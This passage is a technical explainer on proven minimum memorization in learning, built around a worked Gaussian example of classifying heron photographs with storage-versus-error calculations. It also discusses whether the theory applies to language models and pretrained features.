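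These proofs apply when every group is equally common. Brown and colleagues also argue that a learner must store examples from groups so rare that they hardly affect accuracy. Unlike the proofs for equally common groups, that argument relies on the step in the long-tail theorem that Assylbekov and Takhanov corrected.

More data reduces the need to memorize, because fewer groups have only one example. With N equally common groups and N training examples, about 37% of the groups appear exactly once. When the number of examples is well above N log N, probably no group appears only once, and the proof no longer gives a useful minimum for memorization.

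### A worked example with one or more photographs

Feldman and colleagues extend the theory to groups that contain several examples. In their Gaussian problem, the learner must decide whether a new example comes from a particular group or from the background.

Suppose the group is photographs of herons from below, and d = 10,000 numbers describe each photograph. In a background photograph, every number is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The heron photographs share a centre θ, whose coordinates the learner doesn't know. Each number in a heron photograph is

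λ × (the matching coordinate of θ) + noise with variance 1 − λ².

For λ = 0.2, the shared centre accounts for 4% of the variance and noise for the other 96%. With one heron photograph, the learner can proceed as follows:

1. Store all 10,000 numbers.
2. Multiply each by the matching number in the new photograph, and add up the products.
3. Answer "heron" if the total is above 200.

For a background photograph, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of 100. For a photograph of another heron, it averages 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 with about the same spread. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the learner is wrong about 2.3% of the time. If it stored only 2,500 of the numbers, the averages would be 0 and 100 and the standard deviation 50, so even with the best threshold it would be wrong 16% of the time.

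With several heron photographs, the learner can average them first. This reduces the noise, so each stored number becomes more informative and the learner needs fewer of them. Feldman and colleagues prove that any learner with an error of at most α must store at least

(1 − λ²) / (λ⁴n) × (1 − 2α) × log₂((1 − α)/α)

bits about its n heron photographs, beyond what it knows about their centre. The table applies both calculations to an error of 2.3%.

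| Heron photographs | Numbers that the averaging method stores | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,100 bits |
| 4 | 2,800 | 780 bits |
| 16 | 1,000 | 190 bits |

λ has to be roughly proportional to 1/d^¼ for one photograph to be just enough, and the minimum is then of order d/n bits. Storing part of the average comes close to this minimum, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as n is small compared with √d.

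Other problems need less storage as examples accumulate. In the problem with fixed bits, the minimum storage falls by a factor of about four with each additional example. A random bit rarely keeps the same value across several examples, so the learner can soon identify the fixed bits. In a version of the Gaussian problem that uses bits instead of numbers, the learner needs to store almost nothing specific to its examples once it has somewhat more than √d of them, because it can then reconstruct the centre.

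A dataset without singletons can still require a lot of storage. Feldman and colleagues consider k equally common groups and about k log k training examples, so most groups have around log k examples. For the Gaussian problem, each group needs roughly d / log k bits, so doing clearly better than guessing requires n × d bits in total, up to logarithmic factors. The mistaken step in their general argument for mixed frequencies doesn't affect this case, because all the groups have the same known frequency.

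### How closely do these problems resemble natural data?

Feldman and colleagues argue that learning from natural data includes many problems of this kind. A language model turns each context into a list of numbers. Contexts with similar meanings get similar lists, which often lead to the same next word, so the contexts form clusters, many of them rare. To predict well in a rare cluster, the model has to recognize it from a few examples.

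This makes the theory a plausible explanation for why models store details that seem irrelevant, but its quantitative results don't carry over to real models. Real clusters depend on the network's representation and needn't be Gaussian. Brown and colleagues call the assumption that groups are independent a significant simplification for images and language. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't separate the two.

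Real groups share structure, which can help the learner separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. A network that has seen thousands of other birds may have learned that wing shape matters and cloud patterns don't. It could then ignore the clouds in its only photograph of a heron from below. In the independent model, other groups provide no such help.

Pretrained features may reduce how much a classifier must store. In the Gaussian problem, suppose an encoder represents heron photographs so that their common centre accounts for 25% of the variance instead of 4% (λ = 0.5). For one photograph and the same 2.3% error, the proven minimum falls from 3,100 bits to about 60, and the simple method stores about 260 numbers instead of 10,000. This minimum covers only what the classifier stores about the heron photograph, so it doesn't limit how much the encoder has memorized from its pretraining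 images.
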